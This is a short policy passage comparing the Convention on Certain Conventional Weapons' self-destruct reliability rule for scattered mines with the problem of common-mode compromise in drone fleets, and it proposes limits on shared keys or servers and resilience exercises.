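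The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already has a rule about large numbers of weapons, though it concerns mines. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The drafters accepted that some mines would fail to self-destruct and limited the share that could stay dangerous.

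Applying that rule to drones would cover only independent faults. A fleet could meet a one-in-1,000 standard in every ordinary test and still have a flaw that lets an enemy take over all of it. A rule for fleets would have to limit how many weapons one key, server or update can affect, or require an army to show in exercises that it can fight after losing its largest group of connected weapons. Exercises would probably be easier to introduce, because an army can run them without showing its software to outsiders.
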